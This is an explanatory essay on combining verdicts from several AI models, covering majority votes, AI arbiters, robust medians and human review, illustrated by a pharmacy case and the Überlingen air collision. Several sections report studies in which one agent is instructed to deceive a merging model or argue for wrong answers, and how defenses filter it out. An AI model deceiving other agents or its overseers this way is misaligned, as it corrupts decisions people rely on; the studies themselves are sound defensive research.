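For questions with short answers, an AI arbiter is more accurate than a majority vote only if it chooses a correct minority answer more often than it overrules a correct majority. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) therefore measures arbiters by their recovery and retention relative to majority voting.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports how often an arbiter called AgentAuditor found the correct answer. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it did so in 65.4% of cases where only a minority of agents had the correct answer and in 97.3% of cases where the majority did. On harder competition problems, the figures were 81.8% and 91.7%. When only a minority was correct, AgentAuditor found the correct answer far more often than an ordinary language model judge.

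Whether this beats voting depends on how often the majority is right. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor does better than voting when correct majorities are less than 24 times as common as correct minorities. On the competition problems, the ratio must be below about ten. Three independent models that are each right 99% of the time would have a ratio of 99 to 1, so a simple vote would do better.

Training can also improve an arbiter. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to merge solutions to mathematics problems. On four tests, the trained model beat both majority voting and the same model without this training by three to seven points. Such training is easy in mathematics because a program can check the final answer. A pharmacy training an arbiter this way would need thousands of prescriptions for which it already knew the correct verdict.

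### Central and decentralized teams

An arbiter can direct the work as well as combine the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, each with the same computing budget.

In a centralized team, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides up the task, checks the other agents' work and combines it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to one another. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.

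| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues emphasize the last column and conclude that a central orchestrator limits errors that independent agents multiply. The 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity. It does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The middle column, calculated from the average success rates, shows that they failed only 18% more often. Kim and colleagues put the increase for teams at roughly 10% to 30%. Once they controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification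 had no significant effect on performance.

Checking did reduce some errors. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% in independent teams, 11.5% in decentralized teams and 9.1% in centralized teams. Agents in decentralized teams thus achieved most of the reduction seen in centralized teams by checking one another, without a central arbiter.

The type of task mattered more than whether the team was centralized or decentralized. In financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, centralized teams solved 63% of tasks and decentralized teams 61%, compared with 35% for a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, centralized teams solved 28% and decentralized teams 33%, compared with 57% for a single agent. A pharmacy could reasonably have separate agents check for allergies, drug interactions and correct doses, but it would gain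 little by splitting one calculation among several agents.

Kim and colleagues also found that strong agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak agents under a strong one. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a stronger merging model helped on another version of the same web research test, but the two roles differ. An orchestrator assigns work before any agent has found anything, while a merging agent can examine eight finished attempts.

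A central coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models mistakes in agent teams like an infection, where agents pass errors on at one rate and correct them at another. Errors quickly reached most of the team when all messages went through a central agent, and accumulated more slowly in decentralized teams. This is compatible with the lower rate of contradictions that Kim and colleagues found, because an orchestrator can stop an agent's mistake if it detects the mistake, but passes on to the whole team any mistake it accepts or makes itself.

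An orchestrator that leaves warfarin out of its summary for the other agents does the same harm as a clerk who leaves it off the patient's medication list. The pharmacy can prevent this failure by giving every agent the original record instead of the summary.

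## How one faulty model can sway a merging model

A merging model can choose a correct minority answer because it reads the reasons behind each answer, but those reasons can also give a faulty model more influence than a single vote would.

Suppose an update breaks model B in the pharmacy, so that it is wrong about every prescription and invents a convincing reason each time. A majority vote is still right whenever A and C are both right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, the vote is right on 81% of prescriptions, down from 97.2% with three working models, and B can't lower it any further. A merging model has no such guaranteed minimum, because B's reasons might lead it to the wrong answer even when A and C are both right.

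*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem that the voter's result can't change as long as most of the models keep the same verdict. This guarantee fails if the faulty model can change the others' verdicts before they vote.

Making the arbiter impossible to persuade would defeat its purpose. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on legal arguments, points out that a judge is bad if they never yield to a good argument or if they always side with the most convincing advocate.

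### One deceptive agent among seven

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measures how much harm one agent can do in Mixture-of-Agents. Its "3-3-1" arrangement has two layers of three models, followed by a single model that writes the final answer. Wolf and colleagues instructed one agent in the middle layer to mislead the final model.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the final model of an honest team. One deceptive agent on the team reduced this to 37.9%, canceling the whole benefit of the other five agents.

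The other test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model, Mixtral 8x22B, could not see the passage, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. Mixtral got 37.9% right without help, 92.8% with honest agents and 44.3% with one deceptive agent.

This second result probably overstates the danger for an arbiter that can read the original case, since Mixtral had nothing to check the replies against. In an easier version, every agent except the final model saw the whole passage. One deceptive agent then did less harm, and the harm depended on the size of the final model:

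| Final model | All agents honest | One deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 91.8% |

Wolf and colleagues gave the honest agents the correct answers, so a majority vote among the three middle agents would have been right almost every time. Even the largest merging model was right less often than that.

Larger arbiters seem to resist deception better in the table, but not on AlpacaEval. There, larger final models wrote better answers, but one deceptive agent lowered the win rate by about the same amount at every size. On the reading test, the 8B model also scored lowest without help (32.7%, against about 46% for the other two), so it may have resisted less because it had less knowledge to counter a false argument.

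The faulty model's ability also matters when a model merges the answers, whereas voting gives small and large models one vote each. On AlpacaEval, turning one middle agent from honest to deceptive lowered the score by 7.0 points when the agent was Llama 8B and by 11.3 points when it was Llama 405B. Part of this difference comes from losing the larger model's honest contribution.

Wolf and colleagues also tried deleting the deceptive agent's reply, which removed the part of the passage that only this agent had read. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, so the final model did better without that part than with a false account of it.

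### Removing the odd reply

In practice, nobody tells the arbiter which agent is deceptive. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested defenses that look for the reply that differs from the rest. A program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the replies into two groups. On the reading test with the split passage, the defenses performed as follows:

| Defense | Accuracy |
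|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which replies belong together | 55% |
| Run the final model on different subsets of the replies, then take a majority vote | 61% |
| Run it on different subsets, group the results, and merge the larger group | 80% |
| Group the replies and delete the smaller group before merging | 82% |
| No deceptive agent | 92% |

On AlpacaEval, the two best defenses raised the win rate to about 50%, which is as good as an honest team.

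The vote over subsets may have recovered less because three replies form seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive reply is in four of them. If the final model adopts the deceptive answer whenever a subset includes it, the wrong answer wins four to three.

With three replies, deleting the smaller group usually means deleting one reply, so the filter takes a majority vote on meaning before the merging model receives anything. In the warfarin case, it would delete model C's warning as readily as a false claim. It limits a faulty model's influence by limiting the influence of any model that disagrees alone, including those the pharmacy wants its arbiter to consider.

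### Tests with newer models

Wolf and colleagues used models from 2024, and current ones may be harder to fool. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, ran a more recent comparison, though again with fairly small models. Three models discussed each question for three rounds, and one or two of them argued for wrong answers. Either a vote or a merging model, GPT-4.1 mini, then settled the question:

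| Test | One faulty: vote | One faulty: merging | Two faulty: vote | Two faulty: merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 57.3% | 56.1% | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Medical research questions | 44.2% | 38.0% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| General knowledge | 67.1% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 66.1% |

With one faulty member, merging did worse than voting on two of the three tests, though the gap on true-or-false claims is small. Merging did better on general knowledge, perhaps because the merging model, GPT-4.1 mini, was stronger than any of the members and could draw on its own training.

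The vote also became less accurate. Without a faulty member, it had been right on 73.4% of true-or-false claims. The discussion let the faulty member persuade honest ones, which broke the condition that the voter's guarantee depends on. A system can rely on this guarantee only if it collects the votes before the models read one another's arguments.

When two of three members are faulty, a vote usually fails, and an arbiter that reads the arguments is more likely to reach the right answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) found something similar when agents took turns extending a single chain of reasoning. This method did much better than a vote when most agents were corrupted, and about as well when only a minority were.

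How the agents are connected may also matter. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaced one of three agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, with one that gave wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points in the system that had learned which agents should communicate, and by 8.6 to 10 points in the other systems. These drops are consistent with a test of only 70 questions. If the test was that small, the smallest and largest drops differ by just five questions.

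Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured the pull of a single source on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and then gave its own estimate. If the dissenter reports $a$, the others average $c$, and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the dissenter's influence is

$$\frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}.$$

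The dissenter's influence is 0 if the merging model ignores its number and 1 if the merging model adopts it. A plain average of four sources gives 0.25.

The dissenter's influence ranged from almost none to dominant, depending on how it presented its claim. With Opus 4.5, its influence averaged 0.68 when a well-presented claim was sound and 0.67 when the claim contained impossible statistics. In one of the three scenarios, all six models identified this error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. They rarely used that ability when they had to combine sources.

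Warnings were an imprecise remedy. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for reduced the impossible claim's influence on Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also reduced the sound claim's influence by 0.18. The pharmacy could instead have a separate model check each reply on its own before the replies are merged. But when Pradhan and Goley asked models to review single claims, the models also criticized every valid one, so such a check should block a reply only for a specific error that someone can confirm.

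### Judging the source by its record

An arbiter can avoid being persuaded by a faulty model if it ignores the arguments and looks at how often each model has been right. Stan and Napoletano estimate each member's reliability $\mu_i$ from about 25 questions with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, a member's vote then gets the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}.$$

A member that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that guesses has a weight of zero. One that is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its "approve" counts as strong evidence for "reject".

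The best version of this method was right on 81.2% of the true-or-false claims with one faulty member and 89.2% with two. Accuracy rose because a model that is nearly always wrong about such claims is as informative as one that is nearly always right. An ordinary regression on the same records did about as well, at 81.4% and 86.5%.

Discussion also lowered accuracy here. With two faulty members, a simpler version of the method was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the members' first answers, and 73.6% when it used the whole discussion.

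These results depend on the faulty members showing their fault during the 25 questions and continuing to fail in the same way afterward. A model that breaks later keeps its high weight until someone tests it again. If the fault moves from one member to another, past records are of little use.

*Under the Influence* (2026) describes software that extracts only the recommended action from an adviser's message, so the deciding model never reads the argument. Another model estimates how good the action would be, and the software updates its estimate of the adviser's intentions. In the pharmacy, the evaluator would check "approve" against the patient's record without seeing why model B approved. It would also miss any useful fact in model B's argument unless it found that fact itself.

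### How far one score can move a panel

The *breakdown point* of an arbiter that combines numbers measures its resistance to faulty inputs. It is the smallest share of the inputs that someone would have to corrupt to move the output as far as they liked.

Suppose five models score an answer 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The mean and the median are both 8. If a software error turns the 9 into 900, the mean rises to 186.2, and a larger error would move it further. The median stays at 8, even if a second score also becomes 900. It takes one bad score to break the mean and three to break the median, so their breakdown points for five inputs are one fifth and three fifths.

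A program that rejects scores above 10 prevents the worst of this. The last model can still wrongly give a 0, which lowers the mean to 6.2 and leaves the median at 8.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this idea to panels of language models that grade other models' answers. Developers usually average the grades. *RoPoLL* instead uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. This method works for judges that score several qualities at once.

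They tested 13 open models as judges. Even without an attacker, some judges produced output that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded it as a score of zero. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time. If three judges each fail in 3.4% of cases, independently of one another, at least one bad score distorts the mean in about 10% of cases, while two or more outweigh the good score in only 0.3%. (For this particular fault, a simpler remedy is to discard unreadable output instead of counting it as zero.)

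The benefit depended on the type of error that Acharya and colleagues introduced into three-judge panels:

- With errors of unlimited size, the geometric median was up to about 540 times more accurate than the mean. A program that enforces the scoring scale would rule out most such errors.
- When 30% of the judges' score sets had every score replaced at random by the lowest or highest possible value, its error was about 19% smaller on one panel.
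- With scores replaced by zeros or reversed, the two methods differed little.
- With unbiased random errors, the mean was slightly better.

At the 30% error rate, two or more of the three judges are wrong in about 22% of cases. The geometric median is also unreliable in those cases, because Acharya and colleagues prove that it tolerates bad judges only while they make up less than half of the panel.

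### The cost of robustness

A median ignores extreme scores even when they are right, and it uses less of the information in the rest. If three judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 16% larger than the mean's. In tests by Acharya and colleagues with uncorrupted scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and usually about 1% larger.

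*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in forecasting. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events, and the comparison used 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. Douven measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), so lower is better. The mean forecast scored 0.313 and the median forecast 0.343.

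This is weaker evidence for averaging than it first appears, because answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25 and beat both methods. The models were often confidently wrong, and averaging may have helped mainly by pulling their forecasts towards 50%.

A regression that learned weights from 160 earlier questions did better, at 0.241. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights and favored models whose errors differed from the others' over models that were accurate on their own. But it beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

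A pharmacy that averages dose recommendations from several models should check what kind of errors they make. If they usually miss by a little in either direction, averaging uses more of the available information than taking the median. If one sometimes misplaces a decimal point, the median is safer, and that safety is worth a small loss of accuracy on ordinary days.

### Four scouts and one liar

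In Anthropic's August 2026 test with one lying source, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts, including the liar, reported on parts of that world, such as the speed of a route. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to work out whom to distrust.

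Accuracy in choosing routes fell as the lying scout gave false reports more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%, compared with 50% for guessing between two routes. Newer models generally did better across four scenarios. A strong current model resists a lying source much better than an older one does, though these scouts followed a script and could not adapt their arguments to the model choosing the route.

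Anthropic compared the models with two fixed rules. One averages all the reports, and the other excludes the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. The second rule needs only a few lines of code, and no argument can change its result.

The rule's weakness is that it needs time and overlapping reports. Suppose half of a scout's reports are false, and two other scouts cover the same fact a third of the time. The rule then catches the faulty scout after about six reports on average. If only a tenth of its reports are false, this takes about 30 reports, which is longer than the whole task, although such a scout also does less harm.

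The rule also assumes that the two models that agree are right, but two sensors on the A321 near Bilbao agreed and were wrong. If models A and B both lack the hospital record, they will contradict model C every time warfarin matters, and a pharmacy using this rule would exclude the only model that has the record. Before excluding a model, the pharmacy should check some of the disputed cases against the patients' records.

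## Handing the disagreement to a person

Before the pharmacy excludes a model that keeps losing votes, someone has to find out which model was right. Many designs go further and send every disagreement to a person, as the stricter voter did when it referred 95 of 1,000 prescriptions to a pharmacist. The pharmacist then arbitrates those cases. Unlike a voter, a pharmacist can phone the doctor or notice that a prescription makes no sense. But a person can review only so many cases a day, sometimes gets them wrong, and may not have the decisive fact in time.

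### The collision over Überlingen

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), neither aircraft had a relevant technical fault, and both crews were experienced.

Each crew could get advice from the air traffic controller in Zurich and from TCAS, an onboard system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft with TCAS come too close, both crews first get a traffic warning. The two devices then coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

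Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
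| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The crew had already begun to descend, and the discussion ended when the controller called a second time. The copilot objected again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody answered. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction and also descended.

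The aircraft collided because the two crews followed different advisers. Either adviser would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed above the descending Boeing.

TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate, with too little height between them for a reversal.

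The controller was also overloaded and lacked information. A colleague had gone to rest, a night-shift practice the company had tolerated for years, so the controller was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies. A faulty telephone line made it hard to arrange another aircraft's landing. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. TCAS did not automatically send its instructions to the ground, so the Zurich controller did not know that they contradicted the order to descend.

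### Settling priority in advance

The Tupolev's crew could have found support in the rules for following either TCAS or the controller. Their flight manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. International procedures left the decision to the pilot. The BFU objected to this freedom because a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS has. TCAS is also designed for a response within five seconds, which is too short to find out whether TCAS or the controller is right.

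There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. FlightGlobal describes a 2001 incident in which a Boeing 747 pilot ignored a TCAS instruction to climb and came within about 10 meters of a DC-10 whose pilot had obeyed the instruction to descend. In a bulletin from the month of the collision, Eurocontrol (2002), the European air traffic organization, described a Boeing 737 pilot who also followed a controller's order to descend when TCAS called for a climb.

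ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, approved procedures, applicable from 2003, that require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, and never to maneuver opposite to its instructions. The procedures also rank TCAS below warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground, so crews do not have to improvise when one of those warnings conflicts with TCAS.

Eurocontrol (2007) describes a similar conflict under the new rule. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb just before TCAS told it to descend and told an Airbus A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. But the rule has not removed the problem. When Eurocontrol reviewed 90 en-route incidents in 2015, seven were in the most severe category. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed TCAS.

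An adviser can have priority for reasons other than being right most often. TCAS has priority because it issues an instruction only when other safeguards seem to have failed, and because it coordinates both aircraft. The pharmacy should also decide who has priority before a conflict arises. If the software blocks the antibiotic because of a recorded allergy and the doctor insists on it, the pharmacist should already know whether the doctor can override the block. The software that opens the cabinet and the software that updates the patient's record should follow the same ruling.

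### How many cases reach the pharmacist

A pharmacist usually has more time per decision than a flight crew but makes many more decisions. Three independent models that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 27% of prescriptions, and the majority is wrong in only a tenth of those cases.

Suppose the pharmacy handles 400 prescriptions a day and each disagreement takes five minutes to review. The pharmacist gets 108 disagreements a day, which take nine hours to review. An eight-hour shift leaves 12 of them unreviewed, so the pharmacy still needs a rule for those. If a faulty update makes model B wrong about everything, the models disagree on 99% of prescriptions, and 396 cases a day reach the pharmacist.

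Even without a fault, the pharmacist spends about 50 minutes for every majority error in the queue. A tired or busy pharmacist has a strong incentive to approve the majority verdict without reading the case, because this is much faster and right nine times out of ten. The pharmacist may rarely learn of the mistakes, and the pharmacy pays for a human arbiter but gets the accuracy of a majority voter. A careful pharmacist who decides 95% of the disagreements correctly would reduce the errors from 28 per 1,000 prescriptions to between 14 and 15.

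The pharmacist can't correct errors on which all the models agree, because those cases never arrive. The crew at Perpignan got no warning for the same reason. With independent models this hardly matters, but it matters a great deal in the earlier example where some prescriptions are hard for every model:

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Independent errors | Easy and hard prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
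| Disagreements sent to the pharmacist | 270 | 97 |
| Disagreements in which the majority is wrong | 27 | 37 |
| Unanimous errors that the pharmacist never reviews | 1 | 55 |

Each model is right 90% of the time in both columns. The second arrangement gives the pharmacist about a third as much work, but even a pharmacist who never makes a mistake would leave 5.5% of prescriptions wrong.

A low rate of disagreement can reveal this problem without assuming that the models err independently. Suppose three models give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 prescriptions and each is wrong on 100, for 300 wrong verdicts in total. If they disagree on only 100 prescriptions, those disagreements contain at most two wrong verdicts each, or 200 in total. At least 100 more must come from unanimous errors, which contain three each, so there are at least 34 unanimous errors. The pharmacy needs a reliable estimate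 of each model's accuracy to make this calculation.

### More models produce more dissent

Adding models makes the majority more reliable but also makes it more common for someone to dissent. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, covers the first effect. If independent jurors are each right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compared the two effects. They count dissent as visible when at least two advisers are on each side, which takes at least four advisers. For independent models that are each right 90% of the time, the figures are:

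| Number of models | Majority wrong | At least one model dissents | At least two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 61% | 23% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 88% | 61% |

As the number of models grows, both the reliability of the majority and the probability of visible dissent approach 100%. To find which does so faster, suppose each of $K$ models is right with probability $p$. In a large group, dissent is absent mainly when nearly all the models are right, and the probability of this shrinks roughly like $p^K$.

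When a large majority vote goes wrong, it usually does so narrowly, with about half of the models right. There are roughly $2^K$ ways to split the models in half, and each has probability $p^{K/2}(1-p)^{K/2}$. The probability of a wrong majority therefore shrinks roughly like $\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^K$. The two probabilities shrink at the same rate when

$$p = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by $p$ gives $p = 4(1-p)$, so $p = 0.8$. The result is the same if a single dissenter counts as visible dissent.

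If each model is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent, however many models there are. Below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely once there are enough models. This first happens with 14 models at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

Adding models improves the majority's accuracy on either side of the crossing, so the crossing doesn't limit how many to use. It also makes little practical difference near 80%, where both probabilities are almost 1 in a large group. It is more useful for a designer to know that frequent dissent is normal even when every model is competent and independent, so a pharmacy that sends every disagreement to a person creates more work with each model it adds.

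The pharmacy could instead send only close votes to a person. With nine independent models that are each right 90% of the time, about eight in 1,000 prescriptions split the vote five to four, and these cases include 93% of the majority's errors. With three models, every split is two to one, so the pharmacy can't single out close votes.

Correlated errors weaken this method too. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers that were each right 70% of the time. With strongly correlated errors, visible dissent fell from 95% of cases to 63%, while unanimous errors rose from one case in 20 million to one in 66.

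### How people respond to conflicting advice

Some evidence suggests that a little disagreement among AI advisers helps people and a lot confuses them. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba in which one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform to the others, while wider disagreement created confusion. They also cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which a second opinion helped people rely on an AI appropriately only if it did not disagree too often when the AI was right. Agreement can also mislead people. In experiments by Fehrler and colleagues, individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent.

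The order in which people receive advice may also matter. The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. By the time TCAS issued its climb instruction, the crew had already started to descend, and the copilot would have had to persuade a superior to reverse a decision. A pharmacist who first reads that two models approve a prescription may also look for reasons to agree. The pharmacy could ask the pharmacist to read the prescription and record a provisional verdict before seeing the models' answers, though this takes longer.

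### Showing the disagreement or settling it automatically

A merged answer can hide a disagreement from the person who reads it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, proposed keeping disagreements visible when scientists review papers. Their main idea is that whoever writes a criticism should not also decide how much it counts. They describe a version with two separate tracks:

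- An AI model criticizes the paper without scoring it, and people judge the criticism and give the scores.
- People criticize the paper, and an AI model infers a score from each review and checks whether the review supports its claims.

A senior reviewer, the area chair, receives the results of both tracks and decides. No software averages the scores or writes a consensus.

Wang and colleagues tried this on one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected after reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. They used ChatGPT-5.1, four new human reviewers and an area chair. The model inferred a score of 6 from the review that had given a 3, and flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The area chair could examine this mismatch, which a simple average would have hidden, but still rejected the paper.

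All four new reviewers found it easier to judge the AI's criticism than to write a full review, and three thought it improved their work. The area chair found the task neither easier nor harder. The proposal may therefore save time for reviewers but not for the area chair, who settles the disagreements.

The four reviewers gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, much closer together than the original scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared AI criticism may have anchored the reviewers. Two of the four did not consult the paper, so they had little chance of noticing a flaw that the AI had missed. When the model judged its own criticism, it gave the paper an 8 and found no problems. The study used only one paper and had no correct answer to compare with, so it shows that people can carry out the procedure, but not that it leads to better decisions.

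Showing a person every disagreement can create work and false doubt. With 20 independent models that are each right 90% of the time, at least two models dissent in 61% of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong. A person who doesn't know this may distrust a reliable answer. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend explaining how much disagreement to expect and showing the size of the majority. They propose comparing this with showing only the individual verdicts, and with showing one combined answer that the user can expand to see the rest, but they have not yet tested which works best.

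A person can be justified in doubting the majority after a close vote. If 14 independent models are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. A display that showed the 94% figure after such a vote would make the person too confident.

Sasahara and colleagues also recommend showing a minority's warning if it identifies a serious risk, even when the system presents a single answer. In the warfarin case, the screen could show "two models approve, one rejects: possible bleeding with warfarin" next to the patient's list of medicines, and the pharmacist could check that claim in a minute. If model C had only recommended a cheaper antibiotic, the software could record the objection and follow the majority without interrupting anyone. The system has to sort objections into these two groups, and if a language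 model does the sorting, the pharmacist won't see any serious warning it misclassifies as minor.

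## Whether the arbiter itself needs oversight

A pharmacist who settles disagreements can be wrong, and so can the software that decides which objections the pharmacist sees. The case for overseeing an arbiter, whether person or program, rests on a short argument:

1. Every output of the system passes through the arbiter.
2. Redundant channels can't correct a mistake that the arbiter makes after them.
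3. The arbiter can fail.
4. The arbiter therefore needs at least as much assurance as the whole system.

*Assurance* means evidence that a component works well enough for its job. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, cites the computer scientist John Rushby for the same conclusion, that a component that manages redundancy is probably as critical as the most critical task it supports. The aircraft and car standards described earlier treat their monitors and switches this way.

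### Testing the argument

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Rushby, in *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases*, writes that most failures in flight software come from faults in the fault-tolerance mechanisms, which add complexity. Human arbiters fail too. In January 1989, one of the two engines on a Boeing 737 failed near Kegworth in England, and the crew shut down the working one, losing the backup that the second engine was meant to provide.

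The first premise, that an arbiter handles every output, is false for some systems, such as those in which three actuators push on the same part and two can overpower the third.

The second premise is only half true of an arbiter that can only veto. Suppose a pharmacy runs one model that is wrong 10% of the time, always by approving a dangerous prescription, and a checker blocks half of these errors. If the checker breaks and never objects, wrong approvals rise from 5% to 10%, the same rate as without a checker, because a checker that can only veto can't cause a wrong approval. But if it fails by blocking everything, no patient gets a drug, so it is a single point of failure for supplying medicine, though not for keeping dangerous prescriptions out.

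The conclusion is also too strong for a selector, which affects the verdict only when the channels disagree. Three independent models that are each right 99% of the time disagree on about 3% of prescriptions. If the pharmacy tolerates one wrong verdict in 1,000 and nothing else fails, the selector has to be right in about 96.6% of those disagreements instead of 99.9%, though they are the hardest cases. The software that copies the selector's choice to the cabinet handles every prescription, so it still has to be right 99.9% of the time.

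A component can need assurance without needing *oversight*, which means that someone or something watches it in use and can correct it. A majority voter that engineers have fully tested mainly needs checks for hardware faults. Engineers can't test a language model that thoroughly. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the device center of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as acknowledging that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical. An AI arbiter therefore enters use with less evidence than its role requires, and oversight has to make up the difference.

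### Who oversees the overseer

If every arbiter needs an overseer, the overseer seems to need one too. Downer makes this point about aircraft, where manufacturers can't simply duplicate the component that manages redundancy, because the copies would need another component to manage them.

Suppose an arbiter spoils 10 outputs in 10,000, and an overseer catches 90% of these errors but spoils two outputs in 10,000 itself. The overseer lowers the failure rate from 10 in 10,000 to about three. A second overseer of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, lowers it to 2.3, and a third to 2.2. The first overseer therefore prevents seven failures per 10,000 outputs, and the second prevents less than one. However long the chain gets, the system remains slightly less reliable than its last overseer, so its reliability depends mainly on that overseer.

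Oversight can end in a component simple enough to verify. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is feasible only if engineers design the system for it. Downer adds that components that manage redundancy tend to grow complex, and that testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability even for simple ones. The US aviation regulator requires safety-critical elements of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A proof doesn't rely on testing, but it shows only that the component follows its specification, and the algorithm that pitched the Qantas aircraft down did what its designers had specified.

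Designers can also limit the arbiter's powers. A language model that may only choose among existing answers can't invent a dose, and one that may only refer cases to a pharmacist can't approve anything. Ordinary code can enforce both limits. But a model with fewer powers is also less useful. One that can only refer cases will never release a drug that the other models wrongly rejected.

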